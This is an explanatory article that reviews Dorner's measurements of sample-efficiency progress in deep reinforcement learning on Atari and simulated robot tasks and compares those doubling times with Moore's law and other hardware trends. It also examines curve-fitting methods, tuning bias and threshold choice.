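# Does algorithmic progress in deep reinforcement learning outpace Moore's law? Measuring and comparing rates of progress

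## Sample efficiency, Moore's law and doubling times

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts itself so that well-rated behaviour becomes more frequent. In deep reinforcement learning, the part that adjusts is a neural network. Researchers have used it to play Atari games, Go and complex strategy games and to control simulated robots. The early systems needed a huge amount of practice, and later ones need less. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, estimated that the practice needed for a given score has halved every 4 to 24 months, depending on the task. Progress in computer chips is usually measured against Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. These figures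 suggest faster progress in algorithms, but the comparison depends largely on how the amount of practice and the number of transistors each affect the cost of training.

### How a deep reinforcement learning system learns

The learning program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. In the Atari game Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the agent moves the paddle and the environment is the game. At each step, the agent receives an observation (here the screen image; for a simulated robot, perhaps joint angles and speeds) and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which in Breakout is the points just scored. Training aims to maximize the agent's total reward over time. This is difficult because a paddle movement may earn points only many steps later, and the method has to work out which earlier actions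 led to them.

The neural network is a function with many adjustable weights that takes in an observation and outputs a rating for each possible action. In DQN (deep Q-network), the 2015 system that much of the later Atari work uses as its baseline, the rating Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after action a in situation s. One step later, the agent has an actual reward r and a new situation s′, which give the slightly better-informed estimate r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where a′ ranges over the next possible actions and γ is a number just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for a little less. Each update changes the weights to shrink the difference between the two estimates. The weights and the play are random at first, but after millions of updates the ratings are good enough to act on.

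A training curve plots an agent's score against the number of steps it has taken. The curve starts near the score of random play, rises, and usually flattens. To compare algorithms from different dates, researchers choose a threshold score and count the steps each algorithm took to reach it. Dorner defines the sample efficiency of an algorithm that took S steps as 1/S for that task and threshold. Halving the steps needed to reach a given score is easier to interpret than doubling the score after a fixed number of steps, because twice the points in a game need not mean play that is twice as good in any useful sense. The method has a small built-in error because scores fluctuate during training, so an algorithm can reach the threshold early by luck.

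### Why a sample is cheap in a simulator and costly on a robot

A sample is one step of interaction, consisting of an observation, the action that followed, the reward, and the next observation. Atari papers often count video frames instead. The agent typically chooses an action once every four frames and the game repeats it in between, so the 200 million frames per game on which DeepMind trained DQN amount to 50 million samples. Comparing a frame count directly with a step count therefore introduces an error of a factor of four, or two doublings.

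In a simulator, samples cost almost nothing. The program can run faster than real time and in many copies at once, and it can restart after a crash. Dorner points to a system that processed up to 2.4 million frames a second in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game-like tasks, at a price of $25 per billion frames. A robot can only run in real time, so a billion frames at 60 a second take 193 days of uninterrupted operation, and even DQN's 200 million take 38.6 days (which Dorner misprints as hours). If a robot and the person watching it cost $20 an hour, a figure chosen only for illustration, the billion frames would cost about $93,000, several thousand times the simulator's price. Robots also wear out and break, and somebody has to put them back in the starting position. An agent that has barely begun to learn moves more or less at random, which strains the machinery.

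This is why sample efficiency matters outside games. A lab that can simulate its task well may not care whether training takes ten million samples or a billion, but otherwise each sample takes time on a real machine. Labs can reduce this time by training in simulation and transferring the result to the real machine, but success then depends on how accurate the simulation is and how well the learned behaviour transfers. Dorner therefore argues that better benchmark scores need not carry over to real applications unless sample efficiency, or else simulation accuracy and transfer, also improve.

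### Progress in which resource?

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, describes algorithmic progress in its collection *AI software progress* as reaching the same capabilities with less computation. An algorithm can also improve by reaching the same performance with less of another resource. For reinforcement learning, the resources worth separating are samples, compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that training takes), money and elapsed time.

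Sample use and training time can move in opposite directions. By Dorner's figures, DQN trained for 9.5 days on 200 million frames, while MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind system, trained on 20 billion frames in 12 hours using tens of Google's specialised AI chips. MuZero therefore used a hundred times as many samples in about a twentieth of the time. It also reached a much higher score, so this comparison does not measure sample efficiency, but it does show that training time is a poor guide to sample use when many processors work in parallel.

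Samples and compute are partly exchangeable. An agent can store its samples and learn from each one several times, so it needs fewer samples but uses more compute on each. Sample efficiency can therefore double while compute efficiency stays the same or falls. Money is also a poor measure of algorithmic progress. An unchanged program becomes cheaper to run when chips become cheaper, so a drop in cost mixes progress in algorithms with progress in hardware, the two things being compared.

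### Doubling times

Suppose an efficiency improves by a factor F over a period t. If the growth is exponential with doubling time T, the period contains t/T doublings, so F = 2^(t/T). Solving for T gives

T = t × ln 2 / ln F

If the best algorithm needs 200 million frames to reach some score, a doubling time of 10.8 months gives 5.56 doublings in five years (60 months). Sample efficiency rises about 47-fold, and the best algorithm then needs 4.3 million frames. With Moore's law's doubling time of 24 months, there are 2.5 doublings, a factor of about 5.7, and the best algorithm still needs 35 million frames, eight times as many.

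The formula can also convert a measured improvement into a doubling time, but the result is sensitive to measurement error when the period is short. If the true doubling time is 10.8 months and noise in the training curves makes the improvement look half as large as it was, the estimate is a tolerable 13.2 months over five years but 108 months over a single year. With more than two results, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of efficiency over time reduces the effect of such errors, but only if the results span a long enough period.

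A doubling time also doesn't depend on the units of the quantity being measured, so progress in sample efficiency can be compared with growth in transistor counts. It is easy to forget, though, that halving the number of samples reduces the experience an agent needs for training, while doubling the number of transistors on a chip reduces the cost of computation.

### What Moore's law measures

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) described the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest in a given year, a more economic quantity than the one now called Moore's law. Using fewer components spreads the fixed cost of the chip and its package over too few parts, while using more makes too many chips defective. The cheapest number was about 50 in 1965 and had been roughly doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

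Ten years later, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) broke this growth into its sources. Under the annual doubling law, complexity had risen some 65,000-fold since the first planar transistor of 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface on isolation and wiring. He judged that cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the 1970s. Later usage has shortened this to "every two years from 1975".

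The often-quoted 18-month version of Moore's law describes chip performance rather than transistor counts. In 1975 David House, an Intel executive, reasoned that if transistor counts doubled every two years, performance would double every 18 months, because the transistors would also get faster. This held roughly true for three decades because, as Robert Dennard of IBM described in 1974, the power transistors draw per unit of area stays constant as they shrink, so designers can pack in more of them without overheating the chip. That regularity broke down in the mid-2000s, and transistor counts have since been an even looser guide to what buyers of computing care about. They leave out a chip's speed, price and electricity use, and the share of its transistors that do useful arithmetic for a particular program.

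### Hardware measures closer to the cost of training

Most deep learning runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and other chips specialised for parallel arithmetic. The simplest measure of such a chip is how many operations it performs per second. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that this figure has grown roughly 1.6× a year since 2015, doubling every 18 months. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found the same 1.6× growth for the chips in the largest AI computing clusters between 2019 and 2025. For AI chips in general, however, they report only 1.38× a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.28× in 32-bit. They suspect the difference arises because the largest clusters use leading chips rather than average ones.

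Halving the precision of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and the common formats in AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so part of the rise in operations per second comes from less precise operations. An earlier note by Epoch AI on its hardware database puts growth in raw operations at only about 20% a year, before counting smaller number formats and tensor cores (circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices). Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that performance at 16-bit precision grew 36% a year, and attributes this to rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialised for AI. Moore's law is therefore one of several reasons GPUs have become faster.

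Reinforcement learning has to run a simulator as well as update a network, and the simulator often runs on CPUs. Two Atari systems from 2018, Ape-X and R2D2, used hundreds of CPU cores alongside a single GPU. CPUs have improved more slowly than AI chips, as Pilz and colleagues note, so the GPU rates overstate the hardware gain for simulation.

Operations per dollar more closely reflect what a training run costs. The newest estimate, from Epoch AI, divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The measure weights each operation by its number of bits, so switching to a coarser number format does not by itself raise a chip's score. The trend is uncertain, since the 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year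 includes the 41% that Moore's law implies. Growth was also very uneven, at 6% a year until mid-2024 and then close to a doubling per year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate the market. For the longer period since the early 2010s, Epoch AI gives a slower doubling time of about 2.5 years. All these figures use peak performance from the specification sheet, which real programs do not reach.

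The third measure is operations per joule of energy, or equivalently operations per second per watt. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling every two years for leading chips. The 2026 overview repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would correspond to 29% a year. In its own example, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a doubling every 30 months, which is between those two rates. Pilz and colleagues measured an improvement of 1.34× a year for whole clusters, including cooling and power conversion.

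| Hardware measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | 41% | 24 months | 5.7× |
| Operations per second, leading AI chips | 60% | 18 months | 10.5× |
| Operations per second, AI chips in general, 16-bit | 38% | 26 months | 5.0× |
| Operations per second, AI chips in general, 32-bit | 28% | 34 months | 3.4× |
| Operations per dollar, since 2023 | 49% | 21 months | 7.3× |
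| Operations per dollar, since the early 2010s | 32% | 30 months | 4.0× |
| Operations per joule, leading chips | 40% | 25 months | 5.4× |
| Operations per joule, whole clusters | 34% | 28 months | 4.3× |

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. This much faster rate sometimes appears in the same discussions, but it does not belong in the table because it measures how much computing companies use. Most of the growth comes from companies buying more chips and running them for longer, and it would have been possible without any improvement in the chips, at a correspondingly higher price.

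To outpace hardware, algorithms must therefore double their sample efficiency in less than 18 to 34 months, depending on the measure of hardware progress. At the fast end of Dorner's range, a doubling time of 4 months, algorithms improve faster than hardware on every measure. At the slow end, 24 months, they match Moore's law, improve faster than the long-run trend in operations per dollar, and improve more slowly than the speed of leading chips. Dorner's data end in 2020, so the price trend since the early 2010s is a fairer comparison than the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025.

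## Atari games from 2015 to 2019

The Arcade Learning Environment emulates the Atari 2600 console so that learning algorithms can play its games. It became a standard test of deep reinforcement learning in 2015, when DeepMind reported DQN's results on 49 games. Later that year, the paper on DQN's successor, Double DQN, added eight more, and most ambitious projects have used the same 57 games since. This gave Dorner almost five years of comparable results. He found that sample efficiency on Atari had doubled every 10 to 18 months, and concluded that progress had "likely" been faster than Moore's law.

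### Reading sample efficiency off published curves

Atari games award points on very different scales, so researchers convert them to human-normalised scores. Random play counts as 0%, and the average score of a professional games tester after about two hours of practice counts as 100%. World records are far higher, with a median of 4,400%. Dorner summarised each algorithm by its median over the 57 games, partly because papers published training curves for the median more often than for other measures. The median also limits the influence of a few extreme games. *Learning to Play in a Day* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2016) lists DQN's average over the original 49 games as 241%, but its median as only 93.5%. Video Pinball, at 2,539%, contributes 52 points of that average. However, the median hardly reflects progress on the hardest games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where DQN scored 0%.

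Dorner's method resembles the one Hernandez and Brown applied to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They fixed a level of performance and tracked how much computation successive algorithms needed to reach it. Dorner tracked samples instead of computation. On Atari he counted samples in video frames, with four frames per step. Most Atari papers fix the number of frames, usually at 200 million per game, and compare final scores. Dorner avoided this partly because gaining another hundred points may be much harder in one game than in another.

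He used four thresholds, each the median score of a well-known algorithm: DQN, Double DQN and Dueling DQN from 2015, and C51 from July 2017. Many of his training curves came from *Rainbow* (2017), in which Hessel and colleagues combined six improvements to DQN in a single algorithm, also called Rainbow. The medians they list after 200 million frames are 79% for DQN, 117% for Double DQN, 151% for Dueling DQN, 164% for C51 and 223% for Rainbow.

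To find results, Dorner started from papers he knew and went through the 30 most relevant Google Scholar entries that cited the game environment, the benchmark or its first major deep-learning result. He repeated the search for papers published since 2019 and again for those published since 2020, then followed the comparisons in each paper to other papers until he found no new ones. Thirteen algorithms had detailed enough curves for the median score. He dated each algorithm by the first preprint containing the result.

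Rerunning the algorithms would have given a cleaner comparison but required a great deal of compute. *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) estimates that evaluating Rainbow alone takes about 34,200 GPU-hours, based on five days per game, 57 games and five runs of each. At that rate, thirteen algorithms would take about 445,000 GPU-hours, or about fifty years on one GPU, not counting any tuning.

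### Three ways of fitting a trend

Most new algorithms do not set a record for sample efficiency, and the measured trend depends on how the analyst treats them. In his main method, Dorner plots the lowest frame count published so far at each paper's publication date, whether or not that paper achieved it, and fits a straight line to the logarithms. A year of papers without a record therefore adds points at the same level and flattens the line. A second method drops every paper that did not set a record. A third treats the record as a step function in continuous time and fits a line to it, up to an end date that the analyst has to choose.

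An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose five papers report how many frames they need to reach some threshold, with one big improvement early on:

| Month | Frames this paper needs | Best result to date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 100 million |
| 3 | 25 million | 25 million |
| 12 | 60 million | 25 million |
| 24 | 40 million | 25 million |
| 36 | 30 million | 25 million |

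The record improves fourfold, or two doublings of efficiency. Counting only improvements keeps just the first two rows, which gives a doubling time of 1.5 months but leaves out the 33 months of stagnation. Using all five papers gives 30 months. The continuous fit gives 39 months if the staircase ends at month 36 and 18 months if it ends at month 24, so moving the end date by a year changes whether progress appears slower or faster than Moore's law.

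Dorner acknowledges that the main method is sensitive to the dates of papers that set no record. If two more such papers appeared in months 4 and 5, the estimate would rise from 30 months to 44, even though the history of the record would be the same.

For Atari, Dorner's estimates in months are:

| Threshold | Every paper (main fit) | Improvements only | Continuous, to 18 November 2019 | Continuous, to 10 August 2020 |
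|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.8 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN | 9.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 15.4 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 17.0 |
| C51 | 17.8 | 1.2 | 25.6 | 42.6 |

At the three lower thresholds, all the fits give doubling times well below the 24 months of Moore's law. At the C51 threshold, the estimates range from twenty times faster than Moore's law to just over half as fast. Later work tends to quote only a summary. For example, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives Dorner's range over all his benchmarks as 5 to 18 months, although the range in his abstract is 4 to 24 months.

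The C51 row is erratic because the record at that threshold changed only once, and two published numbers are enough to reproduce most of it. C51 appeared in July 2017 with 200 million frames. *Rainbow* reports that its algorithm, which followed eleven weeks later, passed all the earlier ones within 44 million frames. That is a 4.5-fold gain, or 2.2 doublings, in two and a half months. Counting only improvements therefore gives a doubling time of 1.2 months. Fitting a line to the stepped record gives about 26 months if the period ends in November 2019 and about 44 if it ends in August 2020, close to Dorner's figures.

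Moore's law would have delivered a 2.2-fold gain by November 2019, 28 months after C51, and a 2.9-fold gain by August 2020. The record had improved 4.5-fold by both dates, so algorithms were ahead throughout, even though the fitted lines are flatter than Moore's law. The lines are flatter because a jump at the very start of the window adds little slope to a least-squares fit when a long level stretch follows.

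A straight line may also be the wrong model for such a record. An ordinary line fit assumes that readings scatter independently around the trend, but a best-to-date record carries every past gain forward. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) describe the efficiency of Stockfish, a chess program, as a steady drift with random fluctuations and occasional jumps. The largest jump came in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. For a drift with random fluctuations, the natural estimate of the growth rate is the total gain divided by the elapsed time. At the C51 threshold, this gives a doubling time of 13 months up to November 2019, or 17 months up to August 2020.

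That estimate is still very uncertain because it rests on one jump. If jumps arrive at random, one in 28 months is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from one every five months to one every ninety years. No fitting method can narrow this range, so the C51 threshold is weak evidence either way.

### More frames, faster simulation, higher scores

Although algorithms became able to learn from fewer frames, researchers trained them on far more. The largest training runs grew from DQN's 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion in 2020, a 450-fold increase, or a doubling about every seven months. In real time, 90 billion frames is 47.6 years of continuous play for each game.

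Faster data collection made this possible. DQN processed about 240 frames a second, and MuZero, in November 2019, processed about 460,000, or 1,900 times as many. In between, Ape-X reached 217 times DQN's speed in March 2018, and R2D2 reached 356 times in September. On average, speed doubled roughly every five months. The increase came largely from running many copies of the game in parallel on much more hardware, so it doesn't measure the efficiency of the algorithms or the progress of any one chip. Fast data collection also helps explain why few Atari researchers tried to use fewer samples.

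Dorner also tracked the best median score among algorithms limited to 200 million frames and among those with no limit. The score doubled every 12 months with unlimited frames and every 23 months with 200 million. He infers that roughly half the progress in scores came from using more samples, and the rest from better algorithms and more computation. This split is rough because both trends rest on few points, particularly the unlimited one, and different algorithms set the two records. Giving DQN billions of frames might not have raised its score at all, since its training curve had largely flattened.

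The 23-month figure is close to the Moore's law rate, but it is the doubling time for the score, and sample efficiency can double at a different rate. After 200 million frames, Rainbow's median score was 2.8 times DQN's. The two algorithms were published 31 months apart, so the score doubled every 21 months, at about the rate of Moore's law. Rainbow matched DQN's best median after 7 million frames. If DQN needed its full 200 million, sample efficiency rose 29-fold over the same 31 months, doubling every 6.5 months, more than three times as fast as the score.

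How much a higher score represents in efficiency depends on the shape of the training curve. Where the curve is steep, a few more frames raise the score a lot, so a doubled score may represent only a modest gain in efficiency. Where it has flattened, the old algorithm may never reach even a slightly higher score, however many frames it trains on. LASER, an algorithm from 2019, had a high median score at 200 million frames, but its curve rose almost in a straight line, so it reached the older thresholds no faster than its predecessors.

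### Where the gains came from

Almost all the improvements came from off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions they would no longer choose, so they can store old experience and use it repeatedly. DQN already did this by storing past transitions in a replay buffer and training on random batches of 32. Its successors mostly kept the buffer and learned more from it.

Double DQN corrects an error in DQN's learning target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Because the Q estimates are noisy, the maximum tends to be one that is too high by chance, so the agent overestimates the value of its actions. Double DQN uses one network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it, which makes it less likely that the same error affects both. Prioritised replay trains more often on stored transitions for which the network's prediction was badly wrong. Multi-step learning adds up the actual rewards of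 several steps before relying on an estimate for the rest, so a reward more quickly affects the estimated values of the actions that led to it. Dueling DQN estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action in it, and noisy networks add adjustable randomness to the weights to make exploration less haphazard.

C51 introduced distributional learning to Atari agents. It estimates the probabilities of 51 possible values for an action's future reward, rather than just the average. Dorner considers this the breakthrough that ended a slow period and enabled much of the progress that followed. The evidence from Rainbow is less clear. Hessel and colleagues removed each of its six components in turn and retrained the agent. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), prioritised replay and multi-step learning were among the most important components,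 and removing either caused a large drop in performance. Removing distributional learning made no visible difference during the first 40 million frames and mainly lowered later scores. Rainbow matched DQN by 7 million frames and passed every other threshold by 44 million, so almost all of its measured gain in sample efficiency came before distributional learning had any apparent effect.

Obando-Ceron and Castro repeated the Rainbow comparison on small control problems and miniature Atari games. They too found that the full combination was the best overall agent, but adding distributional learning alone to DQN sometimes made it worse. The value of one improvement seems to depend on which others are present, so it is difficult to credit the trend to individual ideas.

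These gains did not require larger networks, since the DQN variants that dominate Dorner's Atari comparison all used networks of about the same size. Some of their changes did add computation, such as the second network in Double DQN. Researchers made Rainbow learn more often from each stored sample only later.

### Did progress stop in 2016?

Dorner found that progress was uneven. C51, which appeared in July 2017, had a median score of 164%, only slightly better than the 151% of Dueling DQN, which appeared in November 2015. He suggests that researchers had already made the easy improvements by the end of 2015 and needed a new idea before they could find more.

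*Learning to Play in a Day* (He et al., November 2016) complicates this account because it appeared in the middle of the supposed pause and is not on Dorner's list of papers. Its method addresses a weakness of ordinary Q-learning, which spreads information slowly. If a reward comes at the end of a long path, each round of updates carries it back by only one step. But the replay buffer contains whole sequences of play. If an agent once collected certain rewards over the next few steps, the best possible play from the same starting point must be worth at least those rewards plus the estimated value of where the sequence ended. This gives a lower limit for Q, and earlier steps give an upper limit in the same way. The method looks up to four steps in each direction and penalises the network whenever its estimate falls outside the limits.

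After 10 million frames, the agent reached a median of 105.7% on 49 games, compared with DQN's 93.5% after 200 million. That is at least a 20-fold gain in sample efficiency in 21 months. A year later, Rainbow needed 29 times fewer frames than DQN to match DQN's score, so on a logarithmic scale about nine-tenths of that gain had already been achieved in 2016. Training the agent took less than a day, compared with more than ten days for DQN, so training time fell roughly tenfold, less than the number of frames did.

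The two comparisons do not match exactly. He et al. used 49 games and reported the best of 40 evaluations during training for each game. This was common practice, but it favours lucky evaluations. They also trained DQN for 10 million frames, and their method beat it on 46 of the 49 games, so picking the best evaluation cannot explain the whole advantage.

Dorner left two further papers from November 2016 out of the efficiency trend because he could not use their results. The training curves for ACER, an algorithm designed for sample efficiency, had unclear axes, and the paper on PGQ did not make clear how the test games were started. The stagnation is therefore partly due to these omissions. Adding the missing results would shift gains from 2017 into 2016 but would not necessarily make the overall trend faster, since the later record would not change.

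### How much error can the result absorb?

The readings contain several kinds of noise. Some plots were too coarse to read exactly, so Dorner interpolated. If an algorithm crosses the threshold early by luck, that reading stays in the record until a better one replaces it. Evaluation methods also differed, as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) documents. The small number of training runs adds more noise. Atari papers commonly use about five, whereas Obando-Ceron and Castro needed 100 on small control problems before their confidence intervals were narrow enough to be useful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) reexamines published comparisons on Atari and other benchmarks with stricter statistics and finds discrepancies.

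Missing results bias the trend in both directions. MuZero reached a median score of 731% after 200 million frames in 2019, but Dorner could not obtain its training curve. If MuZero also learned quickly at the start, the true doubling time is shorter than his estimate. (He writes that he might "underestimate" the doubling time, but the omission would lead him to overestimate it.) But he found no improvement on the full set of games in 2020, and the best sample efficiency he found dates from 2018. His separate searches for recent papers may have turned up more unsuccessful work from recent years than from early ones. This would add points that show no improvement to the end of the main fit and make progress look slower.

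A more serious problem is that Dorner could not retune the old algorithms. DQN was designed to reach a high final score, but not to do so in as few frames as possible. Obando-Ceron and Castro later changed only DQN's optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, and its loss function, the formula that measures those errors. The new combination was clearly better across 60 Atari games. A well-tuned DQN might therefore have reached the original's score in far fewer frames, in which case part of the measured progress is due to better tuning.

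Newer algorithms have the same handicap, which offsets some of the bias. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) reports that quadrupling Rainbow's learning rate to DQN's value made it learn significantly faster. It did not find the benefit from the changed loss function, though it tested Rainbow rather than DQN. Dorner argues that poor tuning distorts the trend only if attention to sample efficiency changed over time, but he thinks it probably increased.

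The choice of thresholds adds another bias. Each of the four is the score of an algorithm near the end of its own training, where its curve is almost flat and a slightly higher score takes many more frames. Suppose an algorithm's median follows the hypothetical curve 80 × (1 − e^(−S/40)), with S in millions of frames. It reaches 79% after 175 million frames but 72% after only 92 million. Lowering the threshold by a tenth nearly halves its frame count but hardly changes the count for a newer algorithm whose curve is steep at both scores, so the measured gain would shrink by almost half. Dorner also notes that published training curves rarely reached the scores reported in the text. The gap was second largest for DQN, which may have made the starting point look worse than it was.

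Even with errors of this size, progress at the DQN threshold would be faster than Moore's law. Between February 2015 and November 2019, Moore's law would have produced a 5.1-fold gain, while the algorithms gained at least 29-fold if DQN needed 200 million frames. If DQN needed only 100 million, the average doubling time up to November 2019 would rise from 12 months to 15. Progress would match Moore's law only if a properly tuned DQN could have reached its final score in about 36 million frames, less than a fifth of what it used. That would be a large error, but the published retuning experiments do not rule it out, since they compare scores rather than frame counts. At the C51 threshold, an error of a factor of two is enough. If C51 had effectively reached its score after 100 million frames, the average doubling time over the same window would be 24 months, the same as Moore's law.

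"Likely" is therefore fair for the level of play that DQN and Double DQN reached, but too confident for C51's. It also applies to a narrow kind of progress. Dorner chose popular benchmarks, and researchers may prefer benchmarks on which they keep making progress. Real robots attracted much less attention. A 2018 set of robot benchmarks had only 31 citations when he checked, and only one of the citing papers reported a result on it. His count also leaves out samples used for failed versions and tuning. It doesn't cover learning from a fixed dataset, where better exploration cannot help and he expects slower long-run progress.

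## Simulated robot control

Dorner also measured sample efficiency on tasks in which an algorithm moves a simulated body by controlling its joints. Sample efficiency doubled every 11 months on average when the algorithm received the exact state of the body, and every 5 months when it received only images. Progress was as slow as Moore's law in only one of the 22 combinations of task and threshold he examined. Progress on the image tasks was the fastest in his study, but that estimate is based on less than three years of data, and later results on the same tasks fall far short of the trend.

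### Learning from states and from images

Both groups of tasks run on MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how jointed bodies move and collide. It runs about 5,000 times faster than real time on a 12-core machine. In 2016 a benchmark called rllab turned several MuJoCo bodies into standard learning tasks, and OpenAI Gym, a popular toolkit of reinforcement learning environments, adapted many of them. Dorner used five from Gym: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2D and HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, and a Humanoid with arms. In each task, the algorithm has to make the body move forward, and it receives numbers such as joint angles and speeds directly from the simulator.

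The DeepMind Control Suite followed in 2018, with similar bodies and the same scoring scale for every task. Each step earns between 0 and 1 point and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the maximum score is 1,000. Dorner chose four of its tasks: Walker Walk, Cheetah Run, Finger Spin (a finger rotates a hinged object) and Ball in Cup Catch. For these tasks, he considered only algorithms that learn from images, which must infer the limbs' positions and movements before they can learn what to do.

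DQN rates every possible action, which doesn't work here because a joint can receive any torque within a range. Most of these algorithms therefore train two kinds of network. A critic estimates Q(s, a), much as in DQN, and an actor outputs an action. Training adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a 2018 algorithm that much later work builds on, also rewards the actor for varying its actions, which helps it explore.

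### Doubling times by task and threshold

Dorner's main fit, which includes every paper, gives these doubling times for learning from states:

| Gym task | Lower threshold | Doubling time | Higher threshold | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 2,000 points | 6.5 months | 6,000 points | 4.8 months |
| HalfCheetah | 2,000 points | 8.8 months | 6,000 points | 7.3 months |
| Walker2D | 1,000 points | 14.6 months | 3,000 points | 10.9 months |
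| Ant | 1,000 points | 16.4 months | 3,000 points | 11.6 months |
| Hopper | 1,000 points | 24.0 months | 3,000 points | 8.0 months |

The doubling times for learning from images are mostly shorter:

| Control Suite task | 400 points | 600 points | 800 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 4.5 months | 3.9 months | 3.8 months |
| Cheetah Run | 3.7 months | 8.5 months | 9.2 months |
| Ball in Cup Catch | 4.0 months | 3.9 months | 3.8 months |
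| Finger Spin | 4.0 months | 4.1 months | 4.3 months |

His two alternative fits usually change these figures by a few months at most, but the choice of threshold can matter much more. On Hopper, sample efficiency doubled every 24 months at a threshold of 1,000 points but every 8 months at 3,000. Over five years, those rates give gains of 5.7-fold and 181-fold.

The scoring rules may explain this. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) describes the reward in Gym's Hopper as a bonus for staying upright plus a bonus for forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The upright bonus is one point per step and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a Hopper that only keeps its balance scores about 1,000. To score 3,000, it has to hop forward quickly. If early algorithms already learned to balance in few samples, later ones had little room to reduce the number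 further. Walker2D and Ant give the same upright bonus, and their 1,000-point thresholds have the next-longest doubling times.

Progress was faster at the higher score threshold in all five Gym tasks, but slower at higher thresholds on Cheetah Run and, for the most part, on Atari. No single correction can therefore adjust for the choice of threshold in every task. A higher threshold can also shorten the period measured, which begins only when an algorithm first reaches that score.

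### Why the image results improved so fast

The Control Suite appeared in January 2018 and Dorner's data end in August 2020, so the trends for learning from images cover at most 31 months. They also start from a result for D4PG, an algorithm that the suite's creators had tested and that Dorner calls a weak baseline. Doubling every four months for 31 months gives a 215-fold gain. If some tuning could have let D4PG reach the threshold with a tenth of the samples, the gain would shrink to about 21-fold and the doubling time would rise to seven months. That would still be much faster than Moore's law, but no longer exceptional compared with the results for learning from states.

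Researchers had also begun to aim directly at sample efficiency, and several of the 2019 papers on control from images made it an explicit goal. Dorner names this as a possible reason for the fast progress.

Much of the gain came from overcoming the difficulty of learning from images. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) found in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* that SAC learned poorly from images and did worse with larger image-processing networks, a sign of overfitting. Their method, DrQ, randomly shifts each stored image by up to four pixels whenever the algorithm trains on it. It also averages the critic's estimates over two shifted copies. After 100,000 simulator steps, DrQ scored 612 on Walker Walk and 344 on Cheetah Run, compared with 604 and 228 for SAC learning from exact states.

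By April 2020, an image-based algorithm could roughly match a standard state-based one on these tasks. Closing that gap produced rapid progress for two years, but once it had closed, further gains had to come from better learning in general. Progress in learning from states, which depended on such general improvements, was about half as fast.

### Learning to walk from one sample

Dorner extended the image trend to test it. If sample efficiency for reaching 400 points on Walker Walk kept doubling every 4.5 months, an algorithm would need only one sample within six and a half years. That period contains 17.3 doublings, a factor of about 165,000, so the trend line must have been at roughly 165,000 samples or fewer in 2020. It would fall below 1,000 samples, the length of one episode, by about May 2023 and reach one sample in early 2027.

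The agent would then have to learn to walk from the result of one random movement, which Dorner thinks is most likely impossible. The exponential trend therefore has to end well before that point.

Suppose, for illustration, that no algorithm can reach the threshold with fewer than F samples, and that research halves the excess over F every T months. The number of samples needed after t months is then

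S(t) = F + (S₀ − F) × 2^(−t/T)

With S₀ = 165,000, F = 5,000 and T = 4.5, the requirement falls to 15,000 samples after 18 months, 5,625 after 36 months and 5,039 after 54 months. The measured doubling time would be 5 months in the first period, 13 in the second and 113 in the third, even though the excess over F still halves every 4.5 months. An exponential can fit the early years well and still forecast later progress badly. The same effect makes progress look slow on tasks that the first algorithms already learned quickly.

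### Mismatched environments and unreadable plots

Gym's tasks exist in several versions, and many papers don't state which one they used. For results up to the end of 2018, Dorner used version 1, and for later results, version 2 or an unstated version. A baseline algorithm performed similarly on both versions of most tasks, but not all, so the switch could explain some of the apparent change around 2019.

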